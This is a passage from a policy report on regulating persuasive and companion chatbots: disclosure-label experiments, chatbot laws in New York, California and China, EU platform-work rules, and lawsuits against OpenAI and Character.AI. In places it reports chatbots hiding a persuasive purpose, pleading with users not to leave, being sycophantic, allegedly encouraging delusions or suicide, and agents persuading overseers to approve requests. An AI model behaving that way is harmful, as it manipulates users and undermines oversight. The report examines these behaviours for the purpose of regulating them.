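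| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

In the main statistical model, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The fuller notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

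The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. People had also noticed the label, since 97.8% of the group that saw only the label recalled it.

People who saw the fuller notice silently argued more with the chatbot, found it more manipulative and rated it 5 points colder, but they were no angrier. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they did not resist by leaving early.

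Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list several limits:

- The notice combined the chatbot's purpose, its method and its instruction to hide that purpose, so the experiment cannot show which part worked.
- They tested one model and one style of persuasion, on British adults, using policies on which earlier chatbots had been unusually persuasive.
- Everyone had to complete two rounds, so the results do not show how many people would ignore a campaign's chatbot after reading such a notice.
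- The effect may fade as people get used to seeing the notice.
- A notice is only as honest as the company that writes it, which is why they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their mind may be reluctant to admit that it did, so some of the drop could be in what they reported rather than in how often they were persuaded. The experiment also doesn't show that the notice helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. If they discounted accurate evidence as much as weak evidence, the notice made them harder to persuade without making them better informed.

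Still, the result is a strong argument against relying on AI labels to limit persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots but require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any use of personal data for targeting.

### Companion chatbots

New York and California passed two of the first American laws on companion chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, but a general-purpose chatbot could qualify. In September 2026, California added much stricter rules for children, known as Adam's Law. In China,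 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025.

| Law | Main requirements | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S-3008C | A notice at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human; referral to crisis services for users who express suicidal thoughts | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | A notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; a published protocol on suicide and self-harm; a reminder every three hours for known minors to take a break | In force since 1 January 2026; Adam's Law replaces its rules on minors; annual reports start in July 2027 |
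| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Age checks, or children's protections for everyone; risk assessments and independent audits; default limits for children of one hour at a time and two hours a day | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| China, draft measures | Notices that the service is AI; a reminder after two hours of continuous use; a human to take over when a user threatens suicide; an easy way to leave | Draft published on 27 December 2025; a final version may differ |

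Enforcement differs too. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot gave him information about the method he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill. The default settings for children must also turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, though some exceptions to the memory rule apply from age 16, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Only a parent can change these settings.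 A related law bans toys with built-in chatbots for four years, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

The 2026 package went well beyond what California had been willing to do in 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, calling SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger". Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that he considered the new package the most important legislation on the subject in American history.

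The earlier rules fit poorly with what researchers know about dependence. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT, so a three-hour reminder would rarely if ever have reached anyone in it. Most people also already know that a chatbot is not human, so the reminder gives them no new information. Nor does it contradict the beliefs of the delusional users Moore and colleagues studied, who thought they were talking to a conscious AI.

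A two-hour daily limit would affect a teenager who chats all evening. The case for turning off memory is weaker, since memory did little to increase attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults. Warmth did more, but it is hard to write a rule about how friendly a chatbot may be. China's draft addresses the problem more directly. It prohibits providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also bars them from obstructing users who want to leave, which would cover the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

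### Dismissal by a platform

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons, and the worker can ask it to review the decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

These protections cover people who work in the EU through a digital labour platform, including the self-employed. A platform counts if it organises their work and uses automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them, as many delivery and taxi apps do. A shop with an AI manager is not a platform, so an employee like the one Luna recommended dismissing would have to rely on ordinary employment law and the EU's limits on fully automated decisions. The rule also does little for someone who takes single errands from AI agents, because an agent that never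 hires the person again has not closed an account or ended a contract.

The person who makes the decision could still approve whatever the software recommends. To help prevent this, the directive requires platforms to give overseers the training and authority to override automated decisions. This will work only if platforms also give them enough time to look at each case.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

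In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began asking several AI companies about risks to children. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is relying on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need a new AI law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish that either company did anything wrong.

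Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. Their central allegation, according to Tech Policy Press, is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

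These claims will be hard to prove or disprove. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but a court may also have to decide whether its replies caused the harm, a problem that researchers have not solved. The states' case over how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT may be easier to decide, since it depends more on what the company knew and what it told the public.

A lawsuit can change a company's conduct without a court finding it liable. In August 2026, Meta settled a 2023 suit over addictive features in its social media apps. Education Week reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its child safety measures. But the settlement took about three years, and a chatbot company may replace its models several times in that period.

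Bankruptcy can also limit what enforcement achieves. Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. On 12 October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy. Futurism reported that investors had once valued it at over $1 billion. The bankruptcy did not establish that its chatbots had caused the deaths, but it may leave little money for families who win damages.

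It also meant that a buyer could acquire users' conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot. In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service would continue and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The attorneys general had good reason to worry, because a new owner would learn from years of confessions to a companion what each user fears, wants and is ashamed of.

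### Influence outside the rules

A system can obey all these laws and still change what millions of people believe. Article 5 leaves out influence that does little harm to each person, and Article 50 requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI but not what its owner wants from the conversation. No law described here bans ordinary sycophancy. An adult who grows attached to a warm general-purpose assistant gets little more than a disclosure notice and, in some places, a crisis referral.

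Few of the rules protect oversight either. Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, an agent should identify itself when it asks for authorisation, but the guidelines do not limit how it argues for approval. An overseer could know that an AI wrote a request and still be persuaded to approve it.

### Free speech and autonomy

One objection to stricter rules is that they restrict speech. People have a right to hear political arguments, including those written by a machine, and a notice that halves a campaign's persuasiveness is a heavy burden. A government that chose which chatbots had to carry such notices could use them against its opponents.

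Supporters of disclosure can reply that a notice doesn't suppress any argument, and that political advertisements already have to name their sponsors. The danger of abuse is a reason to apply the same rule to every campaign, including the government's own. American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects chatbot output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

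The autonomy objection is that adults should be free to choose their own companions. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that restrictions on everyone take real support away from isolated people. Users may then move to downloadable models or roleplay communities, where nobody monitors for harm. Adam's Law also burdens adults, who will face either an age check or limits meant for children.

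Xu and colleagues also reject rules based only on membership in a vulnerable group. No list of such groups is ever complete, and someone who needs no protection now may need it after a divorce. Labelling someone fragile can in itself harm them, and it gives others an excuse to override what they want. The researchers would instead adjust protection according to signs in the conversation, such as growing exclusivity or distress when the system is unavailable. They make a partial exception for children, because a chatbot can shape what a child expects from relationships without any sign in the chat.

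Their proposal would respect adults' choices better than a blanket limit, but it requires the system to keep assessing its user's emotional state. A company that wanted to keep people talking could use the same assessment to find the best moment to plead with them to stay. The proposal would also be hard to enforce, since an inspector can easily check whether an app stops after two hours but not whether it correctly judged that someone was becoming too attached.
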